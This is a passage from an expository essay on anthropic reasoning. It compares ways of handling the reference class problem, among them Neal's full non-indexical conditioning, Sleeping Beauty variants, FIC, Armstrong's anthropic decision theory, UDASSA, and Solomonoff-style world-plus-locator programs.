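But with full background information, the rule fails the freak-observer test. You have read 2.7 K, so you could not be anyone who read 3.1 K. The class shrinks to those who read 2.7 K, and both likelihoods are 1 again. Friederich recognises that you cannot use full information to account for a value you have already measured. If the background information is instead everything you knew just before the reading, you could be any of the 1,000,001 observers, and the ratio goes back to a million to one. The rule therefore passes the test only if you set the reading aside, and it does not determine what you should set aside.

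If you also set aside the fact that you are human, the Jovians return to the class and their existence becomes improbable again. Friederich replies that nobody knows what such limited background information would contain. For instance, it might or might not include results from particle accelerators that humans built, and without knowing this we cannot give the theories sensible priors. He asks that we choose background information that makes it feasible to say which observers we could be and to defend our priors. Hartle and Srednicki had described the same ambiguity in 2007. At one extreme, the temperature of the background radiation is part of what "we" means, so we could not have observed any other. At the other, "we" means any object under 200 kg, and the question is what temperature of radiation a rock might have received.

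The thermometer case still differs from the Jovian case, because an astronomer once knew everything except the reading and could then have worked out what each theory led her to expect. Garriga and Vilenkin reconstruct such a stage for the cosmological constant, the energy density of empty space, which makes the expansion of the universe accelerate. In the mid-1990s astronomers knew that the constant was at most about four times the density of matter. If all values up to that limit were about equally likely, they could have predicted with 95% confidence that the constant would exceed 0.2 times that density.

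One could add to Friederich's rule that the background information must describe a state of knowledge somebody has actually been in. No human has ever known everything except their own species, so this would exclude the Jovians and keep the thermometer. But it would also forbid treating the existence of galaxies as evidence, if every astronomer has always known that there is at least one.

### How much the weighting matters

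Once a rule has fixed who belongs to the class, one must still decide what to count. Garriga and Vilenkin describe a universe with equal numbers of large and small civilisations, whose citizens do not know how large their own is. One astronomer in each civilisation is about to find out. These astronomers should assign a probability of 1/2 to living in a large civilisation, since half of them do. If a large civilisation has nine times as many people as a small one, ordinary citizens should assign a probability of 9/10. Counting civilisations and counting people are both useful, so a cosmologist must say which she is doing.

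The cosmological constant shows how large the effect can be. If the constant is too large, expansion pulls matter apart before galaxies can form. Garriga and Vilenkin assume that the number of observers is proportional to the amount of matter in large galaxies, and that all small positive values of the constant are equally likely before accounting for observer selection. The resulting distribution has a typical scale about three times the value we observe. Integrating their formula gives a roughly 70% chance that a random observer would find a value at least as large as ours, so our value is unremarkable.

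Trotta and Starkman, in *What's the trouble with anthropic reasoning?*, instead weight each universe by the greatest number of observations that its observers could ever make. A smaller constant lets an observer collect more energy before expansion carries it out of reach. It also lets the universe become colder in the end, so that each observation costs less energy. Both effects favour universes with a tiny constant. Trotta and Starkman assume that observers are rare enough not to compete for energy, and the chance of finding a value at least as large as ours then depends on when observers who can collect energy first arise:

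| Time until such observers arise | Chance of a value at least as large as ours |
|---|---|
| 1.37 billion years | 5 in 10,000 |
| 13.7 billion years | 9 in a million |
| 137 billion years | 4 in a trillion |

These figures also depend on a smallest possible value of the constant, without which the total weight would be infinite. Trotta and Starkman derive this minimum from an estimate of how many kinds of universe string theory allows. They claim only that their weighting is as reasonable as counting galaxies and that nothing in anthropic reasoning favours either. They count remembering the constant's value and telling others about it as well as measuring it, which addresses the objection that a civilisation has no need to measure the same constant repeatedly. Their total is therefore close to a count of observer-moments, which Bostrom's strong assumption requires.

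## Methods meant to make the class unnecessary

The rules so far are all ways to choose a good reference class. Several writers have instead looked for a calculation whose result does not depend on that choice, or for a way to do without a class entirely.

### How the class cancels

SSA and SIA each depend on the reference class when used alone. Neal (2006) shows in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that combining them removes this dependence.

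Take two hypotheses, A and B, that you find equally likely beforehand. If A is true, your class has *C*<sub>A</sub> members, and *D*<sub>A</sub> observers have exactly your evidence. If B is true, the numbers are *C*<sub>B</sub> and *D*<sub>B</sub>. SIA multiplies the weight of A by *C*<sub>A</sub>. SSA then multiplies it by *D*<sub>A</sub>/*C*<sub>A</sub>, the chance that a random member of the class has your evidence. The same goes for B, so

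$$P(A \mid E) = \frac{\frac12\, C_A \times \frac{D_A}{C_A}}{\frac12\, C_A \times \frac{D_A}{C_A} + \frac12\, C_B \times \frac{D_B}{C_B}} = \frac{D_A}{D_A + D_B}.$$

The class sizes cancel, so the class only has to include everyone who could have made your observations. Otherwise *D*<sub>A</sub> and *D*<sub>B</sub> would leave out some of those observers.

In the case of the man and the chimpanzee, SSA alone gave heads a probability of 1/2 or 2/3, depending on whether the chimpanzee counted. With both assumptions, the odds of heads to tails go like this:

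| Step | Chimpanzee left out | Chimpanzee let in |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| SIA multiplies by the size of the class | 1 : 1 | 1 : 2 |
| SSA multiplies by the man's share of the class | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |
| Probability of heads | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With ninety-nine chimpanzees, the odds would change to 1 : 100 in the second row and return to 1 : 1 in the third.

The drawback is a preference for populous theories. The formula still contains the number of observers with your evidence, so a theory on which a trillion times as many people share your evidence gets a trillion times the weight. Many people find this absurd, and it is the basis of the Presumptuous Philosopher objection to SIA.

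But the preference is only for observers who share your evidence. Neal's example is the theory that all bacteria are intelligent. There are about 10<sup>21</sup> times as many bacteria as humans on Earth, so SIA multiplies the odds for this theory by about 10<sup>21</sup>. SSA then divides them by the same factor, because a random intelligent being would almost certainly be a bacterium if the theory were true. SSA without SIA only divides the odds, so it treats your being human as overwhelming evidence against the theory.

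### Conditioning on a whole memory

If the reference class always cancels, there seems little point in using it. Neal also thinks it should not affect our beliefs. Bostrom had compared choosing a class to choosing a prior, but Neal replies that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, whereas the choice of a class expresses at most an ethical judgement.

Neal's replacement is Full Non-indexical Conditioning (FNC). You condition on everything you know, including every detail of your memory, but leave out the fact that the memory is yours. Your evidence is then that someone with exactly these memories exists.

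To see why the details matter, suppose you volunteer for an experiment with an unknown number of subjects, *N*, which is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 20. Each subject tosses a coin three times in a separate room. You get heads, tails, tails. If you condition only on some subject getting that sequence, the probability that *N* = *n* is proportional to 1 − (7/8)<sup>*n*</sup>, which gives 0.0093 for *N* = 1 and 0.0690 for *N* = 20. These numbers are wrong, because your three tosses have nothing to do with how many other people are tossing coins.

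But you also know that a subject with your hair colour, your old school and your taste in food got your sequence. Suppose each subject has a tiny chance ε of matching you in all such respects. The chance that at least one of *n* subjects matches you and also gets your sequence is almost exactly *n*ε/8. The factor ε/8 is the same for every *n* and cancels, and the numbers from 1 to 20 add up to 210, so the probability that *N* = *n* is *n*/210. It rises from 0.0048 for *n* = 1 to 0.0952 for *n* = 20. You get the same answer if you reason about yourself, because an experiment with more places was more likely to recruit you.

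For the man and the chimpanzee, FNC gives 1/2 without requiring anyone to decide whether chimpanzees are observers. There is one man whichever way the coin lands, and he has the same chance of having exactly your memories. If there are instead two men in the dark on tails and one on heads, somebody with your memories is twice as likely to exist on tails, so heads gets 1/3, as it does under SSA and SIA together.

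Full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) still needs a rule for what counts as having a memory. Schneider and Olum's examples of tapes and decoders are as hard for FNC to handle as they were for the minimal reference class.

### Beauty and the Prince

Neal defends these answers with a test he applies to Sleeping Beauty, a problem the philosopher Adam Elga described in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and later put her back to sleep. If the coin landed tails, they also give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. The problem is what probability she should then assign to heads.

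Those who put the probability of heads at 1/2 point out that Beauty was certain to wake at least once, so waking tells her nothing new. Neal puts it at 1/3. He argues that even if the two days are alike in every way that matters, they will differ in some detail, such as whether a fly on the wall crawls up or down. Tails therefore gives two chances for somebody to have exactly the experience Beauty is having now, while heads gives only one.

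Neal's test adds a companion who shares Beauty's information. The Prince sleeps in the same room, and the experimenters wake him on both days however the coin lands, with the same drug in between. If he wakes and sees Beauty awake, he should give heads 1/3, because he was certain to see this on tails but had a 1/2 chance of seeing it on heads, when she is awake only on Monday. Nobody in the debate disputes his answer. Beauty can hear his reasoning and knows every fact he knows, so Neal sees no reason for her to accept 1/3 for him but keep 1/2 for herself.

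With SSA alone, what Beauty should say depends on the class:

| Beauty's reference class | Her share on heads | Her share on tails | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own wakings | 1/1 | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| Her wakings and the Prince's | 1/3 | 2/4 | 2/5 |
| All human wakings | 1/(*N* + 3) | 2/(*N* + 4) | about 1/3 |

Here *N* is the very large number of other wakings. With the class in the second row, the Prince also gets 2/5, so the two agree. Neal proves that companions who use SSA without SIA generally agree only if both are in the class. That narrows the choice of class, but it also requires you to know everyone you should agree with before you can start.

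A defender of 1/2 can answer that Beauty and the Prince are in slightly different positions, because he could have woken to find her asleep and she could not have observed that. The remaining dispute is whether two people who know all the same facts can rationally disagree about a coin because only one of them could have observed the other outcome.

Neal also gives a version without drugs. A sailor visits women in two ports and tosses a coin. On tails, he has a child with each woman. On heads, he has a child only with the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook that he has not yet read. You are his child, and you do not know the order of the cities. Your mother was certain to have a child on tails but had only half a chance on heads, so she will give heads a probability of 1/3. It would be strange for you to disagree with her. If you both then learn that your city comes first, you should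 both go back to 1/2, because you would have been born either way.

These stories are good arguments against the narrowest classes, but they do not support FNC's preference for theories on which the universe is simply larger. Neal can find no companion whose reasoning would justify that preference, and he concedes that most people find it unreasonable.

### When every memory exists somewhere

FNC works only if it is unlikely that anyone else has exactly your memories. To check this, Neal compares the number of possible memories with the number of observers. If each of the 10<sup>11</sup> neurons in a brain stored a single bit, there would be about 10 to the power of 30 billion possible memories. If every star in the observable universe had a planet with ten billion people, replaced over ten billion generations, there would have been 10<sup>42</sup> observers in all, so observers in a universe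 of that size should not expect to have duplicates.

In such a universe, FNC also deals with freak observers. Under theory T1, a million observers read 2.7 K and one reads 3.1 K, while theory T2 reverses the numbers. If you read 2.7 K, somebody with your whole memory, including that reading, is a million times more likely to exist under T1 than under T2, so the measurement is strong evidence for T1.

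In a large enough universe, we would expect a million exact duplicates of you who read 2.7 K under T1 and one under T2. If duplicates arise independently, the chance that at least one exists is practically 1 under T1 and about 63% under T2, so the ratio of the chances falls from a million to about 1.6. In an infinite universe both chances are 1, and the reading doesn't favor either theory, as with the minimal class.

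Neal admits this. Theories of inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion in the early universe, imply that space is infinite, and he suggests ignoring the infinity for now. He doubts that the difference between a vast finite universe and an infinite one can matter for conclusions about our own neighbourhood. That is sensible as a working habit, but FNC gives different answers in the two cases, so someone who takes inflation seriously has to abandon either FNC or the evidence.

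FNC has the same problem in a small world when observers are very simple. If a subject's entire memory were "heads, tails, tails", she would have no further details to condition on, and FNC would give her the wrong figures of 0.0093 and 0.0690.

### Putting the selection back

Neal mentions a variant, Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC), in which you also condition on being this particular observer. He imagines that everyone has a unique "essence" and somehow knows what it is, but he dismisses the idea as mystical. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) revives FIC without the essences.

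Their reasoner, Alice, conditions on two things: that someone with exactly her memories exists, and that a random draw from the reference class picked her. By the ordinary rules of probability,

$$P(\text{Alice exists and is selected}) = P(\text{Alice exists}) \times P(\text{Alice is selected} \mid \text{Alice exists}).$$

The first factor comes from FNC and the second from SSA. Brewer and colleagues compare this to a computer simulation of a universe in which beings may or may not arise. If none do, the program reports that. Otherwise, it picks one at random and prints its details, which are your data. The random draw represents having no reason to expect one being's memories rather than another's, and nobody has to believe that it really took place.

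Suppose Alice was born in Wales and has spent her whole life in a jail cell. She has read about Wales and the USA but has no idea how many people live in either. If each Welsh person has a chance ε of having exactly her memories, the first factor is ε times the Welsh population. The second factor is 1 divided by the combined population of both countries. Their product is ε*f*, where *f* is the Welsh share of the combined population.

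Alice began with all values of *f* from 0 to 1 equally likely, which gave Wales a probability of 1/2 of being the larger country. Multiplying by *f* and rescaling turns her flat prior into the density 2*f*, so

$$P(f > \tfrac12 \mid \text{born in Wales}) = \int_{1/2}^{1} 2f \, df = 1 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac34.$$

Alice is wrong about Wales. By the same reasoning, somebody from Monaco would be 75% confident that Monaco has more people than the USA. Brewer and colleagues reply that every Bayesian method misleads the minority of people who have unusual data. If one of two countries has 99% of the people, 99% of those who reason like Alice will favour the right country.

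### Shares instead of populations

FIC brings back the reference class with its second factor. Brewer and colleagues argue that this does no harm. Let Alice's class grow to include everyone in the United Kingdom and North America. The second factor now has a larger number in the denominator, and the result looks different. But the Welsh share of the new class is a product of two other shares:

$$f(\text{Wales} \mid \text{class}) = f(\text{UK} \mid \text{class}) \times f(\text{Wales} \mid \text{UK}).$$

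The probability of Alice's data is proportional to each share on the right. To estimate what share of the UK is Welsh, she multiplies her prior for that share by the share itself, as she would if her class were the UK alone. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the reference class problem appears only because people write their unknowns as population sizes. When they write them as shares, any class large enough for the question will do. Brewer and colleagues argue informally and leave a formal theory of reference classes for later work.

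They argue for FIC over FNC with a calculation about life in the universe. Suppose life could begin at *N* sites, begins at each with probability θ, and then leads to conscious observers with probability φ. Alice does not know either probability even roughly, so she uses log-uniform priors, which treat each factor of ten as equally likely. Under FNC, the probability that somebody has her memories is *N*θφε. Multiplying her priors by this cancels the extra weight they give to small values, so she can become 99.9% sure, in her cell and without ever having seen the sky, that θ is greater than one in a thousand.

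Under FIC, with conscious observers as the class, the conclusion no longer follows. If there are *M* observers, the chance that one of them is Alice is ε*M* and the chance that she is then the one drawn is 1/*M*, so the product is ε for any nonzero *M*. Alice therefore learns only that at least one observer exists, which is evidence against values of θφ much below 1/*N* but does not distinguish between values well above it.

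Neal answers such cases with an argument from astronomy. If intelligent species were very common, one of them would probably have colonised the Earth or made itself known, and then nobody would remember an apparently empty sky. This limits how crowded a galaxy FNC can favour, but it doesn't remove the preference for larger universes.

### Does a large enough class always give the same answer?

The condition on size matters. If Alice wants to know what share of the UK is Welsh but puts only herself in the class, the draw is certain to pick her. The second factor is then 1, and FIC reduces to FNC.

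The result also depends on Alice's priors. She can work out the two shares separately if her beliefs about them are independent. Otherwise, the result for one share includes an extra factor, which is the value she would expect the other share to have if she knew the first. Brewer and colleagues derive this factor and say that dependent priors are the norm. But the other share is a share of the class, so the extra factor can change when the class does.

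In the case of the man and the chimpanzee, the chance that someone has the man's memories is ε whether the coin lands heads or tails, so only the draw matters. FIC therefore gives heads the same probabilities as SSA, which are 1/2 if the chimpanzee is outside the class and 2/3 if it is inside. Writing the problem in shares does not help, because the human share of the class depends entirely on the coin, being 1 on heads and 1/2 on tails.

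Brewer and colleagues could say that the class is large enough only if it includes chimpanzees, because the coin decides whether a chimpanzee exists. The probability of heads would then be 2/3. But we can enlarge the class again to include 98 men in another building who exist however the coin lands. The man's share of the class is then 1/99 on heads and 1/100 on tails, so the probability of heads is 100/199, or just over 1/2.

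Their calculation about life has the same weakness. If the class is all living things, and bacteria and the like vastly outnumber conscious observers on any planet with life, then the size of the class depends on how often life begins but hardly at all on φ. The chance that Alice exists still rises in proportion to φ, and nothing in the denominator offsets this. With her log-uniform prior, she becomes 99.9% sure that observers arise on more than one in a thousand planets with life. FIC was supposed to prevent this sort of conclusion.

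This class contains the one Brewer and colleagues used, so they can hardly object that it is too small. They also say that a class need not have anything to do with consciousness, and that one could apply the method to rocks. Their claim holds for questions like the one about Wales, when the shares are independent, but not in general. The formal theory they have postponed would have to include the conditions under which it holds.

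### The people you care about

Neal thought choosing a reference class was at best an ethical judgement, so he kept it out of his probabilities. Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) keeps the ethical judgement but drops the self-locating probabilities.

In Armstrong's version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, each time Beauty wakes she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she works out the highest price she would want to pay, knowing that she will make the same choice at every waking because she cannot tell them apart. If she cares about her total gain across all wakings, then at a price of *x* pounds she gains 2(1 − *x*) on tails and loses *x* on heads. The two balance at *x* = 2/3, so she bets as if tails had a probability of 2/3. If she cares about her average gain per waking, she gains 1 − *x* on tails and loses *x* on heads,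 which balance at *x* = 1/2. In both cases she uses only the fair coin's odds and her own preferences, without considering how likely it is to be Monday.

The reference class comes back when she averages over other people too. If she cares about Ω others who exist on heads and tails alike, her average gain on tails is 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + Ω) and her average loss on heads is *x*/(1 + Ω). The highest price is therefore

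$$x = \frac{2 + 2\Omega}{4 + 3\Omega}.$$

This is 1/2 when Ω is 0, 3/5 when Ω is 2, and close to 2/3 when Ω is very large. SSA gave tails the same three probabilities when Beauty's class contained only her own wakings, when it also contained the Prince's two, and when it contained everybody's. Armstrong calls the two problems closely analogous. Here the formulas are identical, so an SSA reasoner who widens the class bets exactly like an averaging altruist who cares about more people.

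Selfish agents are harder to deal with. In one version of the problem, there is no Beauty on Sunday, and the experimenters create either Beauty or Snow White on heads and both on tails. If Beauty cares only about one physical person, she loses nothing on heads when Snow White exists instead, and she should pay up to 2/3. If she counts whoever exists on heads as herself, because their minds are the same, she should pay only up to 1/2. Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable idea.

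Armstrong extends the method from identical agents, who must decide alike, to different agents by using what he calls a self-confirming linking. This is a restriction on their joint decisions that comes true if they all believe it, such as "we will both buy or both refuse". An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts such a linking with anyone who will do the same, and then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds.

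The theory does not specify how different agents should divide the gains from cooperation, and Armstrong says it is incomplete without a rule for this. It also does not specify whom an agent should care about. Someone who only wants to know the temperature of the sky gets advice on how to bet instead of an answer, and that advice depends on her preferences.

### Credences that nothing compels

Adlam reaches a similar conclusion by doubting the probabilities themselves, specifically pure self-locating credences. These are credences about which position you occupy when all the candidates belong to one possible world and feel exactly the same from inside. In Elga's example, Dr Evil receives a message saying that somebody has made a perfect duplicate of him. He may know every physical fact about both men and still not know which he is. Waking without an alarm and wondering what time it is does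 not count as a pure case, because your body determined the one time at which you woke, and a scientist could estimate it without knowing how things seem to you.

Betting arguments usually assume that everyone's winnings count equally. Adlam adapts an example from the philosopher David Albert to show that winnings need not count equally. Someone makes five copies of you, assigns them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random, and keeps them in comas for a year, feeding each in proportion to its number. When the copies wake, each must bet on its own number. If they want the most winners, they should all bet on 1. If they give more importance to a heavier copy's winnings, they should all bet on 10, provided that the copy numbered 10 ends up weighing more than the two numbered 1 put together. Neither aim is irrational. Once you have chosen how much each copy's winnings matter, the "right" credences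 are those values rescaled to add up to 1.

With an ordinary credence, you still have facts to find out after you choose your goal. For example, a gambler who wants to make money has to learn how the dice are weighted. In a pure case, no experiment could show that one assignment of credences was more accurate than another, because you would first have to say whose accuracy counts.

This undermines less than it may seem to, because Adlam defines uncertainty as pure only when it is between exact duplicates. The prisoners in Bostrom's dungeon have different memories, so each can ask whether the prisoner with a particular set of memories is in a blue cell. That is a question about the world, and Adlam agrees that such questions often have a rationally compelling answer. Most real cases are like this because a person's memories are detailed enough to single them out, which is also why FNC works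 in those cases.

Adlam's scepticism therefore applies in roughly the cases where FNC fails, which are universes large enough to contain duplicates. Adlam allows that there may be a rationally required way to divide our credence between whole worlds, but says that we may then split each world's share among its duplicates as we like. Suppose that an astronomer has many duplicates, some about to read 2.7 K and others 3.1 K. If she may divide her credence among them as she likes, she need not expect the more common reading, and it is hard to see why the reading should then require her to prefer T1 to T2. Someone who accepts Adlam's position needs another account of how evidence works in a very large universe.

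### Being all of one's copies

Brian Tomasik, who writes on ethics and the philosophy of mind, proposes thinking of oneself as all of one's copies at once. Dr Evil would then not need to ask whether he is the original or the duplicate, because "I" refers to both. On this view, one is not randomly drawn from a set of observers, so no reference class is needed.

The idea fits well with Armstrong's Beauty, who decides once for all of her wakings, but it does not by itself fix the odds of a coin toss. If tails produces two identical men in the dark and heads produces one, you exist either way. We still have to decide whether existing twice makes tails more likely, and SIA and its critics disagree about that.

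The proposal also needs a rule for when two things are copies, and copies can stop being copies. In the incubator, "I" refers to both men until the lights come on. Then one man sees a black beard and the other a white one, and "I" refers to only one of them. The man with the black beard can reasonably ask what probability he should have given to seeing it, and the fact that he was both men a moment earlier doesn't determine that probability.

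## Splitting a prediction program into a world and a locator

The methods described so far begin with possible worlds and divide each world's probability among the observers in it. A Solomonoff inductor begins with only the record of its own observations. A program that prints this record using accurate laws of physics also needs a locator, which specifies where in the world to read, because the laws give the state of every place at every time.

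### Three programs for one record

Suppose a program of *w* bits generates a world of 1,024 cells. Sixteen of the cells hold robots, which never move, and each robot records what its sensor detects. You are one of the robots, and exactly three others have the same record as you so far. Three of the four of you are about to see a red light, and the fourth a green one. The *w* bits determine all of this, but you can't tell from them which light to expect.

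At least three kinds of program print your record:

| Program | Length in bits | Length if *w* = 500 and *d* = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the record, with no world | *L* | *L* |
| The world, plus the coordinates of a cell | *w* + 10 | 510 |
| The world, plus a robot detector and a number from its list | *w* + *d* + 4 | 544 |

The coordinates take 10 bits because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. The detector is a procedure of *d* bits that searches the cells and lists the sixteen robots, and 4 more bits pick one of them. Neither number needs an end marker, since the size of the world and the length of the list determine how many bits to read. The *w* bits include the instruction to print the chosen robot's record. *L* is the length of the shortest program that prints the record without generating a world, so it may be much less than the record's length if the record has an obvious pattern.

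Generating the world saves bits once *L* is greater than *w* + 10, or greater than *w* + *d* + 4 if the detector is the cheaper locator, which here requires *d* to be less than 6. With the numbers in the table, the turning point is 510 bits. Say that your record does not compress, so that each observation adds one bit to *L*. After 300 observations, the copying program is 210 bits shorter than the coordinate program and has 2<sup>210</sup> times its weight. After 600 observations, the coordinate program is 90 bits shorter. Each further observation then doubles its advantage, because copying costs another bit and the world program produces the observation anyway. (Four sets of coordinates fit your record, and together they weigh as much as one program of 508 bits, so the real turning point comes two observations earlier.)

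For every copying program that ends with a red light, another of the same length ends with a green one, so you should give red a probability of about 1/2 while the copying programs dominate. Once the world programs dominate, you should give it 3/4, because the four sets of coordinates are equally long and three of them lead to red. If the fourth robot had a shorter locator, the probability of red would be lower.

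### Creating a mind and finding it

Wei Dai and Hal Finney developed this idea on a mailing list about theories in which all possible universes exist. Dai (1998), in *possibilities for I and Q*, compared several ways of assigning probabilities to observer-moments. One gives each observer-moment the whole prior probability of its world, much as SIA does. Another divides that probability equally among the world's observer-moments, much as SSA does with the universal class.

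If each robot counts as one observer-moment, the first rule gives it a weight of 2<sup>−*w*</sup> and the second gives it 2<sup>−*w*</sup>/16, or 2<sup>−(*w*+4)</sup>. The detector program would have the second weight if the detector took no bits. Dai rejected the first rule because simple worlds with enormous numbers of observer-moments would dominate the weighting, and he noted that neither rule works for a world with infinitely many.

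Dai's other option was to apply Solomonoff's prior directly to the bit string that encodes an observer-moment, rather than to worlds. Dai thought one advantage was that the result depends less on how we define an observer. Nobody has to count the observers in a world before assigning a probability to one of them.

This direct approach seems to have an absurd consequence. A very short program can count through all the strings of bits and will eventually print the one that encodes your mind, so you would most likely be a product of that program. Finney (1999), in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, credits Dai with the answer, which is to count the information needed to find the mind as well as the information needed to create it. A record of *L* bits is one of 2<sup>*L*</sup> strings of that length, so pointing to it in the counting program's output takes about *L* bits,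 roughly as many as copying it out.

Finney applies the same reasoning to a vat of water. Billions of molecules collide in it every moment, and we could select a few collisions whose pattern matches the firing of someone's neurons. But selecting them would take something like a full simulation of the brain, so the vat contributes almost nothing to the probability of that person's experience.

For our universe, Finney estimated that a locator could take fewer than 1,000 bits, about 300 of them to find a brain-sized piece of space. The 300 is about right, since the visible universe has room for roughly 3 × 10<sup>83</sup> brains and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 277. The total looks too low, because the locator must also contain instructions for turning the motions of particles into a record of what the brain experiences. But Finney put the experience at gigabytes or more, so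 even a million-bit locator would be far shorter than a copy of the experience.

### UDASSA and its difficulties

Finney (2005) summed up the view as "UD + ASSA", now usually written UDASSA. The universal distribution (UD) gives a string the probability that a universal machine will print it when fed a random program. The absolute self-selection assumption (ASSA) is that you should regard your present observer-moment as randomly selected from all observer-moments. UDASSA weights this selection by the universal distribution, so observer-moments with shorter descriptions count for more. Finney strongly suspected in *UD + ASSA* that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer.

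The universal distribution has a guarantee like the one for Solomonoff's log loss. LessWrong's *UDASSA* page explains that any other sampling method can beat it only by a factor that depends on how complicated that method is. If a rule based on some reference class takes 50 bits to describe, it can give your observations at most about 2<sup>50</sup> times the probability that the universal distribution does.

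That does not remove the reference class from Finney's version. His principle is that you are more likely to be an information object with a high measure, meaning a high probability under the universal distribution. The number 3 has a very high measure, and Finney admits that the principle seems to suggest you might be the number 3, or a table. He answers that we must consider only objects similar to us in nature and complexity, which is a vague reference class. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, expects that there are not vastly more aliens than humans, nor vastly more future people than people alive today. Both predictions, like the doomsday argument, depend on which other beings one includes.

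*UDASSA*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, suggests that an agent could instead leave the number 3 in the distribution and not care about it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's simpler solution is to drop the self-selection assumption and just do Solomonoff induction. You know your record, so you can discard every program that prints something else, including the ones that print 3.

Finney's list of problems includes the choice of universal machine, since which of two experiences has the higher measure can depend on the machine. He also worried about the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe splits at every quantum event. If each split doubles the number of branches, the locator needs one bit per split to single out a branch, and it soon becomes longer than the experience. Finney considered two solutions, that most branches somehow contain us or that many-worlds is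 false. If many-worlds is false, a short pseudo-random generator would have to produce all apparent quantum randomness, because a program that listed every random outcome would be enormous. He found neither solution very attractive, though he preferred the second.

Adding up the programs' weights makes this problem smaller. Suppose that a distant atom's decay splits the world but doesn't affect your record. Specifying either branch takes an extra bit, but both branches contain your record, so together their programs weigh as much as one program did before the split. The effective number of bits needed to specify a branch is therefore minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of branches that contain your record. This may still be large, because your record depends on many accidents of history, but it no longer grows with every split in the universe.

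Dai eventually gave up the view. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), he called it flawed but useful as a stepping stone. He feared that people would program it into an AI, which could then never accept that anything uncomputable exists, whatever evidence it saw. He later adopted updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy for all the situations it might be in, without first working out which one it is in.

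### Christiano's pair

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, reached the same view, apparently without knowing of the earlier work. In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011), he proposes that the probability of an experience falls exponentially with the complexity of the computation that embodies it. He says people usually use simplicity to choose a universe and some other principle to place themselves in it, whereas he applies simplicity directly to the experience. In a second post nine days later, he wrote the shortest description of himself as a pair (*U*, *x*), in which *U* describes his universe and *x* describes where to find him in it. In the world of 1,024 cells, *U* takes *w* bits and *x* takes either 10 or *d* + 4 bits.

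A commenter objected that anyone who has the universe and the pointer can work out the observer's mental state, so the state alone can't be more complex than the pair, and Christiano should conclude that only his own mind exists. Christiano replied that he uses a simplicity prior only on subjective states, not on centred worlds. He calls this an empty sort of solipsism, because other people's mental states are just as easy to describe. The universe enters his account because he thinks the shortest program for his mental state generates the universe and then points to him.

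The commenter was right about the inequality. A pair (*U*, *x*) gives only an upper bound, to within a few bits, on the length of the shortest program for your record, which could be much shorter. The commenter suggested compressing an explicit description of the mental state, which might amount to placing it in a smaller, simpler universe quite unlike ours. All of general relativity and quantum mechanics may not be implicit in the mind of Socrates, or of a cow.

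The shortest program that predicts Socrates' experience may well not describe our universe. He had seen falling stones and the phases of the moon but no particle tracks, so a cruder world could account for his record in fewer bits. Christiano makes his claim only for someone who has "seen enough of the universe", and the toy example has the same condition, since the copying program is shorter until the record is long enough. An inductor with Socrates' record would be right to prefer the cruder world. But then most of the measure of Socrates' experience would come from a world that isn't ours, and we could not assume that a person's locator in our universe determines how much their experience weighs.

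### A theory of everything with an address

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter reaches the same division from the philosophy of science. Earth-centred astronomy gave way to sun-centred astronomy, and physicists now discuss multiverses. At each step the proposed world became larger and our place in it more remote. Hutter argues that beyond a certain point, larger theories lose predictive power. For example, the theory that everything happens is very short and never wrong, but it gives no reason to expect one observation more than another.

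His remedy is to require that a complete theory of everything have two parts, the usual objective theory and an observer process that extracts somebody's observations from the world. We should prefer whichever pair reproduces the observations with the smallest total length. Like Finney's counting program, the theory that everything happens then fails because its observer process would have to be about as long as the data.

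Hutter's rule selects a single pair, whereas a Solomonoff inductor adds up the weights of all the programs that fit the data. In the robot example, his rule produces a four-way tie between sets of coordinates, and we would need to add up the tied programs' weights to get the probability of 3/4 for red. If one robot's locator were a single bit shorter than the others', the rule would select that robot, while adding up the weights would give it a probability of only 2/5.

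### Starting from the observer's state

The physicist Markus Müller does not want to take the world as a starting point. *Information-theoretic idealism* (2024), the slides for one of his talks, describes the standard way to predict what will happen to you, which is to use physics to predict how the world will evolve and then locate yourself inside it. Müller thinks this causes problems when people are copied, or when the universe contains many randomly formed brains with false memories.

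In *Law without law* (2017), Müller starts instead from the state of an observer, which is all the information she has at a given moment, written as a string of bits. What she will experience next depends on the algorithmic probability of each possible next state, given her past states. Algorithmic probability is Solomonoff's weighting of programs, under which simple regularities dominate, so her experiences will usually look as if a simple external world produced them. That world is then a consequence of the theory. Müller claims that the puzzle of the random brains disappears, because the number of such brains in a universe does not enter into the calculation of what she sees next.

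In this scheme, the reasoner needs no locator for herself. Suppose a computation produces the experiences of a woman called Abby. Her history is, by definition, whatever it outputs. But if Abby meets a friend, Bambi, she needs a separate map that reads Bambi's experiences out of the same computation. The chances this map gives for what Bambi will see may differ from the chances that apply from Bambi's own point of view. Müller calls a being for whom they differ a probabilistic zombie.

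UDASSA gives each observer-moment a weight but does not link one moment to the next. Müller's basic question is what "I will observe". Dai had postponed that question in 1998, arguing that nobody can test an answer because we only ever have our present experience and our memories.

Müller's approach doesn't assume that the world is real, but it may still depend on locators. Algorithmic probability sums over all programs, including those that generate a world and read off one position in it. If those programs dominate, as Finney and Christiano expect, your chance of seeing red next still depends on the lengths of the four robots' locators, even if Müller treats the world as only a feature of the calculation.

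### Two assumptions about the program

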